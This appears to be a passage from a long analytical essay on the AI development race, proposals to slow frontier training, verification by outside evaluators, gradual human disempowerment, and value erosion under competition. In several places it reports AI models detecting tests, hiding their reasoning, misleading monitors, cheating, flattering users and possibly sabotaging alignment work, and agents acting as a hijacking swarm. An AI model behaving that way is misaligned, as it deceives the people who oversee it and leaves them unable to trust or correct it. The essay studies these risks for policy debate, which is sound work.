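Amodei's other reason is that a careful company can change how its competitors behave, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of a responsible practice, and he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after hearing this from a few people. He concedes that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds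 up the whole field.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is encouraging others to run two races, one towards better safety and one towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks this is a bad trade if even the best company's precautions are inadequate. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would discover this in time.

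### From relinquishment to pacing

Calls to hold back are much older than these companies. In 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He feared that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology could copy themselves and escape control. He proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up development of the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. This would also have compromised a human value, because it asked scientists to restrain the curiosity that many of them prize most.

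In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The leading companies carried on. Elon Musk signed the letter and now runs a competing AI company.

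Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense, because researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. This is a reasonable point about experiments, but it implies that the best time to slow down comes only when models are already becoming dangerous. Governments and companies could also have used six months in 2023 to work on laws, inspections and agreements between companies, which did not require more capable models.

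In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The earlier proposal had been for a pause of fixed length.

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners, while models were becoming harder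 to monitor because they could detect when they were being tested. He also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify continuing. If he is right about that, some of the hostility driving the race is mistaken, and companies could reduce it without any change in the technology.

### Amodei's three steps

Four days later, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Two things had changed his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had behaved like a fanatical collective. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm with greater capabilities might take over the entire internet, using a persistent network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three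 steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

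Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. The other two depend on other people, as one would expect from the race model, because they would slow a company down.

Rivals answered Amodei's call for a slowdown within a day or so. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed and promised evaluators the same access. OpenAI had already paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the essay pointed in the right direction and linked it to his company's proposal for an industry-wide standards body, as Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reported. None of these replies included a specific limit on the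 pace of development.

The agreement still led to a lawsuit. On 18 September, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs also cite the employees' July statement as an early sign of coordination. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own for safety, and object only to rivals agreeing to do so.

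Antitrust law makes that distinction. It forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they offer, but it lets a company choose to be careful on its own. In the example above, the company that is careful alone expects 30.6, the worst figure in the table, while an agreement to be careful would bring both companies to 57. Armstrong and colleagues recommended such agreements as a way out of the race. But the plaintiffs' lawyer has a point when he warns against leaving safety to private deals among powerful companies, because an outsider may find it hard to tell a safety agreement from a cartel.

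Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one. Both may be right, since each company can admit evaluators or publish standards on its own, but an agreed limit on speed is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reported that the Trump administration had rejected the idea of an exception. A law that set the same limits for every company would avoid the problem because companies would not need a private agreement.

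### The November delay

On 24 November, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared that unreleased models were too unsafe to release. More than two dozen sources said AI's power was outgrowing human control over it. Some thought the problem could be fixed and others wanted training to stop, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. They were particularly worried that training with rewards teaches advanced models to get around safeguards, and that the strongest models increasingly hide their reasoning. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements might slow its releases.

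Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these fears are among thousands of employees. But they have access to models that outsiders have never seen, and their account of models that mislead their monitors is specific enough for an independent evaluator to check.

Six days later, Amodei announced in his second essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the internal numbers that a thief would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier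 model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the six-week delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. Much of the progress continues during the delay because Anthropic's other research goes on. The waiting period has a larger effect because it stops Anthropic from using its newest model to help build the next one. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. A 60 to 90 day wait would delay it by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to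 5 months.

These outputs come from an uncertain model, but they explain why Amodei and his critics describe the same delay so differently. Six weeks is a real sacrifice for a company with a lead of only a few months, but it hardly changes the date by which society has to be ready.

Lifland also disputes how much time is needed. Amodei has written that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland's group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. By Amodei's estimate, American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so if the United States slowed down alone, it would probably lose its lead before gaining even the year or two he wants. Amodei would restrict China's access to advanced chips and seek its cooperation on safety. Lifland's group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show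 China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei rejects both a pause and a ban as infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz wants him to separate the two objections by saying whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, the disagreement is mostly about enforcement, but if not, it is about the value of AI itself, which no treaty could settle.

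### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics offer a simpler explanation for why companies warn about AI and keep building it. They argue that the warnings are good for business, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and rules that its maker helped write may burden competitors more.

The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the first charge. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. In October, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, listing it as a risk to investors in the prospectus for its share sale. It kept releasing products in the meantime, including new Claude models ten days before the listing.

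In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes the second charge, though he accepts that Amodei is sincere. He argues that each proposal benefits Anthropic, which wants the government to require the whole industry to do the testing Anthropic already does, and he notes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the listing. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points to a similar tension at Musk's xAI, which raised $20 billion to expand. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily compared the plan to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guests.

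The marketing theory does not fit Coxon well. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, and said he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value, though he still held equity in OpenAI. IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that Altman told Fortune it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public in 2026, given concerns about safety. The fear is also much older than the companies, and outside investigators documented the July attack.

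The evidence from share prices is inconclusive. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* says the shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time on the day of the Axios report. It is not clear that the report caused the fall.

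A warning can be sincere and correct and also profitable. The charge that the rules would favour Anthropic deserves more weight than the charge that its warnings are marketing, because it concerns the content of the rules and who would write them. It is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to draft the rules, but it does not show that the industry should go faster.

### What would make pacing verifiable?

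Anthropic's delay shows how little outsiders can check at present. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original date for pretraining or will see when it begins. The prospectus offers some reassurance, because false statements in it carry legal risk. But Anthropic still decides when its security and alignment are good enough to proceed. To verify a delay, somebody independent would have to know the plan in advance, see records of the computing power used, and apply a standard for restarting that the company could not quietly change.

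Embedded evaluators could do some of this. Amodei promised them desks, badges, company laptops and permissions much like those of Anthropic's own risk staff, and the first had started work by November. Mowshowitz says the companies have not delivered the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

Giving evaluators access without authority may not be enough. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also expects that evaluators paid a fifth as much as the employees beside them would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He suggests comparing them instead to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. Public funding and a legal right of access would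 address both of his worries if evaluators could also publish their findings without the company's consent.

Some limits are easier to check than others. Lifland's group favours a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research and development, while Amodei would block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. An evaluator can measure computing power, but has to judge whether safety has improved enough, and the science for judging that is still weak. Anthropic's 14-day wait falls between the two. An evaluator could check records for any use of a new model during that time, but the rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which research counts.

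An agreement with China would require all this in a country that American inspectors have no right to enter. The US and Chinese governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would help each side learn of an accident but would not show whether the other had slowed down.

The race model also suggests that inspectors should be careful about what they reveal. A leading company that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions, but it has one less excuse if it has proof that the rival is keeping its own. Evaluators could therefore publish whether each company is observing the limits and keep the details of its progress confidential. Armstrong and colleagues caution that secrecy can make trust harder to build, so evaluators would need to be independent enough for rivals to believe their reports without seeing the evidence.

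## Could people lose control gradually, without any AI rebelling?

Limits on frontier models would not stop people from handing more of their work and decisions to existing models. Some writers think people could lose control this way even if no AI ever disobeyed, and two of them argued this before the electronic computer existed.

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, who later wrote *Erewhon*, the novel Turing cited. Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life that people were breeding, and predicted that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected this to happen without a conquest. People would keep improving machines because it served their interests, and machines would treat people kindly because they needed people to feed them, repair them and build their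 successors. Butler called for every machine to be destroyed immediately, and said that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

Butler's letter is partly a joke, with a passage on courtship between steam engines, but its argument is serious. People are protected by the machines' need for them, which Butler saw would last only until machines could reproduce without human help.

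E. M. Forster wrote about the opposite dependence in his 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. People live alone in underground rooms, and a worldwide Machine feeds, houses and connects them. Officially it is still a human tool, with a Central Committee and a procedure for complaints. But people serve it with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence", and nobody understands all of it. When a gasping noise spoils the music, a lecturer named Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. She threatens to go to the Central Committee, but learns that she can reach it only through the committee she is complaining about. In time she stops minding the noise, as others stop minding the stinking bathwater. Then the Mending Apparatus breaks down, and the civilisation dies with the Machine.

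Butler worried that machines would stop needing people, while Forster worried about people becoming dependent on a machine. The modern argument for gradual loss of control includes both concerns but relies more on Butler's.

### The argument in six claims

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and his co-authors set out the argument in a paper of January 2025, which makes six main claims:

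1. Large social systems such as markets and governments broadly serve people today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. Two things keep these systems serving people: deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and the systems' need for human labour and thought.
3. As AI takes over the labour and thought, both of these weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
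5. The systems affect one another, so people who lose influence over one will find it harder to keep influence over the rest.
6. If several systems drift together, people could permanently lose the power to command resources or affect what happens.

None of the six requires an AI that seeks power or a sudden jump in capability.

Most of the argument depends on the second claim. People exercise explicit control when they deliberately use votes, purchases and strikes to get a result. Implicit control is a safeguard nobody designed, and it exists because institutions cannot run without people. A company that wants to dump poison in a river needs a driver, a manager to give the order and an accountant to hide the payment, and any of them may refuse or tell someone.

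Explicit control often depends on implicit control. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and an employer who didn't need them could wait indefinitely. Voting depends on labour less directly, since a pensioner's ballot counts as much as a worker's, but a government needs some reason to hold the election and accept the result. It is hard to test how much of that reason comes from needing people, because every large society so far has needed most of its adults to work or fight.

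### The economy

Kulveit and his co-authors use coffee to show how a market follows people's wishes. If people want coffee and can pay for it, growers, shippers and cafés have a reason to supply it without anyone ordering them to. McGeever (2026), in *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low*, puts consumer spending at about 70 per cent of US output. Most people get the money they spend by working. Kulveit and his co-authors treated labour's share of US output as fairly stable at about 60 per cent.

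That figure is now too high. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated the share at 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, down from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 and the lowest since its records began in 1947. By a separate Commerce Department measure, wages and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of all the income the country generated in the third quarter. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since 1929.

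AI cannot explain most of this fall in labour's share. Mother Jones' *It's a bad time to be an American worker* (2026) traces the trend back fifty years, and McGeever attributes it to workers' weaker bargaining power, technological change and globalisation. The figures therefore do not show that AI is disempowering people, but they do show that labour's share can fall for decades in a democracy without voters reversing it. That is a reason to doubt that politics would automatically correct a decline caused by AI.

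Consumer spending is also a poor measure of who steers the economy. McGeever notes that the wealthiest Americans may already account for most household spending. The total could stay at 70 per cent of output while most people lost influence over what the economy produces.

### Culture and the state

People control culture explicitly by choosing what to read, watch and teach their children. They have also controlled it implicitly, because until recently all culture depended on people to make it and pass it on. A custom that left its followers unable to feed themselves tended to die out with them. An economy run by AI could keep such a custom going, so values that help people live would have less of an advantage over other values.

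*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay that disputes much of the argument, calls this a great point but doubts that culture would turn against people as long as they had most of the money. It argues that AI might produce nearly everything people read and watched, but they would still decide what to pay for. People who chose badly would also visibly suffer, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

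People have implicit control over the state because it needs them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. When a ruler orders troops to fire on a crowd, they sometimes refuse. Automated police would remove that uncertainty. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly argues that labour-replacing AI would reduce society's incentives to care about people and make existing powers harder to dislodge. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially any work people can.

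### How a loss spreads

If people lost influence in only one domain, they could use the others to repair the damage. Voters whose wages had collapsed could tax AI profits and pay themselves an income. But people with less money also have less political influence, and a government that depends on AI companies may write property and tax law to suit them. If AI systems also produce most of the news and entertainment, they may make these economic and political changes seem normal. Each loss then makes the others harder to reverse.

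People could begin to lose control while they still appear to be doing the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations, suggests that people working alone will first lose out to teams of people and AI, whose output may already express human values less faithfully.

How bad the result would be depends on whether the disempowerment is relative or absolute. Suppose output grows tenfold while people's share of it falls from all to a fifth. They are twice as rich as before but no longer control most of the economy, which is relative disempowerment. If their share falls to a twentieth instead, they have half of what they started with. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure what they need, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and his co-authors compare people in that condition to cattle on an industrial farm, a much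 bleaker picture than Butler's well-kept horses and dogs.

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models a future in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker, while labour's share of output approaches zero. Labour's share can shrink without workers becoming poorer. If wages stay at 60 while the rest of output grows from 40 to 5,940, labour's share drops from 60 per cent to 1 per cent. The model supports the relative form of disempowerment but does not imply the absolute one.

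### A state that no longer lives on wages

A hypothetical country illustrates how AI might change a government's need for its citizens' consent. The government taxes wages at 25 per cent and profits at 12.5 per cent. AI then triples the country's output and takes over most of its jobs, but tax rates stay the same.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
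| Profits | 40 | 280 |
| Tax from wages | 15 | 5 |
| Tax from profits | 5 | 35 |
| Total revenue | 20 | 40 |

Before the change, three quarters of the government's revenue comes from taxes on wages. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) gives about the same share for US federal taxes on labour. If a third of the workers stopped work for a year, the government would lose a quarter of its revenue, even ignoring the damage to profits. After the change, the same strike would cost it about 4 per cent. The citizens have lost most of their power to make the government listen by refusing to work, even though nobody has passed a law or taken away a right.

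The government could raise the tax on profits to about 20 per cent, replace all the lost wages, and still pay for everything it did before. Citizens can vote for that, and they will probably get it if elections still decide who governs. But the government would now risk much less by ignoring an election. It would have more to fear from the owners of AI companies, who supply most of its revenue and may threaten to move abroad.

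Even this revenue may not last. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood describe a possible second stage in which AI systems run companies by themselves and reinvest nearly all the surplus in data centres and power plants, leaving little profit to tax. They recommend relying more on consumption taxes first, and perhaps later taxing the resources that such systems accumulate. They compare taxing these resources to harvesting, where taking more now leaves less to grow, so the best rate depends on how much people value the present over the future.

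Both taxes would raise money, but neither would necessarily restore the citizens' leverage. If most people lived on government payments, taxing their spending would only return some of the government's own money. Taxing AI systems would require a government still willing to act for its citizens and strong enough to collect the tax.

*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, argues that this scenario is close to implausible because displaced workers have usually found other jobs and economic growth makes up for a fall in labour's share of income. In its model, US tax revenue would stay below its starting level only if labour's share fell from 57 per cent to about 21 per cent within ten years.

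The calculation is reassuring about the size of the budget, but the argument about consent concerns who supplies the money. Under ITIF's assumptions, revenue in that tenth year would match its starting level, but the share from taxes on labour would have fallen from well over half to about a third. The model's growth rate of more than 4 per cent a year also appears to include inflation, so revenue could lose much of its purchasing power before the model showed a decline.

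### Would a rich democracy stop listening?

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI output, compares such a government to rentier states, which get more of their income from oil or other natural resources than from their citizens' work. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent heavily on public jobs, subsidies and services. These two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment, because their citizens live fairly well but cannot vote their rulers out.

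Resource wealth does not have to end democracy. Norway has collected enormous oil revenues and still holds free elections. Rich democracies also look after millions of people whose labour they don't need, such as pensioners, who are often among the voters politicians are most afraid to offend.

These cases make it unlikely that a government stops listening to people as soon as it can do without their work, but they don't show what happens when it can do without almost everyone's. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still depends on its workers and taxes them. Pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. The order of events may matter a great deal, since institutions that people built while they had leverage might survive its loss. That would be a reason to settle rules on ownership, taxes and automated policing early.

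### Couldn't the owners just tell AI to stop?

Another objection is that most people might lose influence, but not everyone would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI earns no wages, all income goes to human owners of capital. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between easily copied systems might keep those wages very low, and governments could tax whatever remained. The heads of the leading states and companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power, and these leaders are few enough to agree on a response. The essay concludes that extreme concentration of power is more likely. Its guess is that disempowerment of all humans despite technically aligned AI is ten times less likely than either such concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

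The guess comes from notes that the essay calls very rough, but the objection is good. As long as AI obeys somebody, at least a few people can still direct, correct and stop it. Most people might hardly notice the difference, but it affects the remedy, because citizens can try to restrain a small group with laws, elections and broader ownership.

The assumption that leaders would coordinate is more doubtful. The heads of the main AI companies publicly agreed in September that the industry should slow down, but have not settled on a common limit. They might try harder if they expected to lose their own power, but so far awareness of a danger has not been enough to make them coordinate.

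The essay also gives a more convincing version of the argument, in which there are about 20 frontier companies, hundreds of firms that adapt their models, and AI systems that do not seek power but flatter their users and play down distant risks. Customers prefer these systems. Careful people either use AI less and lose ground to those who use it freely, or adopt beliefs that justify using it. Owners still have the legal power to stop all this, but fewer and fewer of them want to. The essay argues that such moderately misaligned AI probably would not stay that way for long, because millions of copies could be working on alignment and would either improve it or turn out to be sabotaging it. Today's models do seem moderately misaligned, since they mostly follow instructions but sometimes cheat. It is unknown how long they will stay that way.

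Replacement may not be slow everywhere, which would leave people less time to understand it and respond. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model of firms that can combine people and machines, in which replacement can be gradual or sudden. If firms mix the two, the human share of their work can shrink smoothly as AI improves. If each firm is either all human or all machine, a small improvement in AI can make the machine firms cheaper and wipe out the human ones all at once. An official watching employment for an early warning might then see very little until it was too late for those firms.

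### The economists and Kulveit

The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen but remained "very far from convinced". He asked when humans had ever been in control. He expected cheap copies of AI models to spread ownership widely, and saw no reason why AI systems in China and America would collude against people. He argued that an individual already has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but that societies hardly ever unite that way.

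His point about ownership is stronger than his point about collusion. The argument doesn't depend on AI systems conspiring, because each company can replace its workers for its own reasons, and competition between companies makes this more likely. Checks and balances among AI systems would protect people only if people held some of the power being balanced. Lone individuals are safe partly because employers and governments need the population they belong to. Wide ownership of AI, however, would give people money and influence that didn't depend on their work.

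Kulveit answered economists more generally in February 2026, in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, objecting that their models assume what is in dispute. A property right is often just a row in a database run by a state or company, and it has value only if someone with power enforces it. Economists who assume that people will live on their investments are therefore also assuming that the political system will still protect their property. Economists also usually assume that only humans consume and that human preferences are fairly stable, but Kulveit thinks advanced AI might influence adults' preferences as easily as parents influence a five-year-old's.

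He also disputes the standard argument that comparative advantage will keep people employed. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because he frees her to spend that time on law. But an AI system does not have to choose between tasks if someone can start another copy. A person's labour is then worth only what the extra copy costs to run. Comparative advantage could still hold while wages fell to one ten-thousandth of the legal minimum.

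Kulveit's complaint about hidden assumptions is fair, but it also applies to his own side. He calculates that an analysis with a 60 per cent chance of being right on each of ten questions it ignores, any of which could overturn it, has a 0.6 per cent chance of being right overall. By the same arithmetic, six independent claims, each 60 per cent likely to be true, have a less than 5 per cent chance of all being true. The disempowerment argument's six claims are not independent, which raises the chance that they are all true, but the later ones still need their own evidence.

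### Would people put up with it?

People in these scenarios seem strangely passive. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the paper by Kulveit and his co-authors describes only feedback that makes matters worse, and leaves out the usual responses to disruptive technology, such as organised resistance, new political movements and open conflict. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the machine-breakers were.

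Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can restrict how companies use AI. Global and permanent disempowerment would have to overcome all these differences. He adds that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could provoke a reaction large enough to change how AI develops, which he calls a "social singularity".

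This corrects a weakness in the argument, because a forecast that leaves out resistance will exaggerate how smoothly people lose influence. But people need leverage to resist effectively. The screenwriters had it because studios needed scripts, and many revolutions succeeded because soldiers changed sides. Kulveit and his co-authors briefly consider a revolt and expect AI-assisted security forces to hold it back. If they are right about implicit control, people will have less power to resist later than they have now. Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that AI could spread for a long time, much as the gradual scenarios describe, before any revolt began.

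### Low influence and permanent loss

People can have little influence today and still get it back later, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses two quantities. H, which runs from 0 to 1, represents how much effective influence people have at a given time. Q is the probability that they will avoid losing it permanently, given some hazardous process. A country under a short military occupation might have an H close to 0 and a high Q. A country with free elections might have a high H but a low Q if it was about to hand its courts, army and public records to a system that it could never replace.

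Delegation alone does not prove either kind of loss. People often delegate while keeping the power to change the rules, challenge a decision or choose another supplier. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people may even gain control over a result by handing the decision to an AI system that decides better than they would.

The evidence so far is indirect and mostly concerns whether people are losing influence. A falling labour share suggests that workers have less economic influence than they used to, but it is almost no guide to whether they could regain it. To judge that, researchers would have to find out whether a government could still run its essential services if it switched off a particular AI system, whether it could change suppliers, and whether its police and army still depended on people who might refuse an order. Failure to regain control by a certain date would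 not prove the loss permanent, since people have overthrown regimes that had lasted for centuries. But those regimes needed their subjects' work, taxes or military service, so their fall is less reassuring about a regime that needed none of these.

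## Can competition for more capable AI change what a society values?

People who keep the power to steer AI might still use that power badly, or not at all, if competition to build AI changes what they care about. Writers have given three arguments that this could happen. Groups that give up values that put them at a disadvantage may grow faster than groups that keep them. People may come to want a means, such as a high score, more than its purpose. And the pursuit of intelligence may damage what makes intelligence worth having. All three changes could affect people who never use a chatbot.

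### Selection against costly values

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) gave an early version of the selection argument. He imagined digital minds, perhaps copied from human brains, competing for work. Much of what people enjoy, such as humour, art, dancing and conversation, may have evolved partly as hard-to-fake signals of health and intelligence to potential mates and allies. An employer who could inspect a digital mind directly would not need such signals. Minds that did nothing but work would earn more, pay for more copies of themselves and crowd out the minds that still took time for fun. In Bostrom's bleaker scenario, competition eliminates even consciousness because it uses resources without improving the work, and an advanced civilisation continues with nobody able to enjoy anything.

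The blogger Scott Alexander made the idea more familiar in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), with an example about fish farming. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. But each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700. Then an owner called Steve switches his off and earns $999, while the others earn $699. Other owners notice and copy him. Once 400 farms have switched off their filters, Steve earns $600 and the farms that still use filters earn $300.

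The incentives are much like those in the race between AI companies. But the lake example also shows how a value can disappear without bankrupting the people who hold it, because the owners can imitate Steve. Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* quotes Alexander's general rule for competitions in which someone can sacrifice another value to get ahead: "Those who take it prosper. Those who don’t take it die out." The survivors end up about as competitive with each other as before, but without the value.

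Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, calls this process value erosion. Competitors may cut safety to gain performance, and Dafoe (2022) extends this point to anything else that reduces performance in a high-stakes contest, such as privacy and relative equality. He also cites the talking points Mark Zuckerberg prepared for a congressional hearing, where Zuckerberg planned to answer calls to break up Facebook by saying that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies. The US Defense Department long prioritized keeping a human in the loop, but even supporters of the policy conceded that this was impossible when a weapon must respond instantly. Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that technology "merely opens the door" and that military and economic competition forces people through it.

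### How fast could a value disappear?

Suppose two countries have economies of equal size. One insists that a named person approve every important decision an AI makes, and its economy grows by 3 per cent a year. The other doesn't bother, and grows by 5 per cent. Let p be the first country's share of their combined output, a its growth rate and b its rival's. Then, after t years:

p/(1−p) = its starting value × ((1+a)/(1+b))^t

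The left-hand side is the size of the first economy divided by that of the second. It starts at 1 and is multiplied each year by 1.03/1.05, or about 0.981, so it falls to 0.51 after 35 years and 0.146 after 100. The first country's share of the two economies' combined size therefore drops from a half to about a third, and then to about an eighth.

Small changes in the assumptions matter a great deal:

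| Assumption | Growth rates | Share after 35 years | Share after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value costs two points of growth | 3% and 5% | 34% | 13% |
| It also builds trust, which earns back 1.5 points | 4.5% and 5% | 46% | 38% |
| A general slowdown takes one point from both countries | 2% and 4% | 34% | 13% |
| A rule makes both countries observe the value | 3% and 3% | 50% | 50% |

A rule that binds both countries equally removes the effect because it makes their growth rates the same. A general slowdown hardly changes it. Proposals to slow AI development would therefore give safety researchers more time, but they would not protect a value that one country keeps and the other drops. To protect that value, an agreement would have to require both countries to keep it.

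British factory law worked like the last row of the table. A mill owner who disliked working children for long hours still had to compete with owners who did not mind. Parliament limited children's hours in textile mills in 1833, and in 1847 it set a ten-hour day for women and teenagers. The economist Nassau Senior had argued that shorter hours would ruin the mills because they made all their profit in the last hour of the day, but the mills survived. The law restored a value that competition had pushed out of the mills, at a much lower cost than Senior had predicted. However, Parliament had authority over every British mill, and no legislature has that authority over every country that builds AI.

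The formula also applies only if the cost compounds. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it roughly 2 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. If such spending does not change the growth rate, a country that starts with half of the combined output has 49.5 per cent of what remains after the spending, and it has the same share a century later. Its share keeps falling only to the extent that the spending replaces investment. Many costly values are probably more like this campaign than like a permanent two-point cut in the growth rate.

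The scrupulous country's economy can keep growing even as its share shrinks. At 3 per cent a year, it is 19 times as large after a century. The country can still keep its scruples, unless its rival uses greater wealth to seize its territory, outbid it for energy or dictate the terms of trade.

### Competitors who will not make a deal

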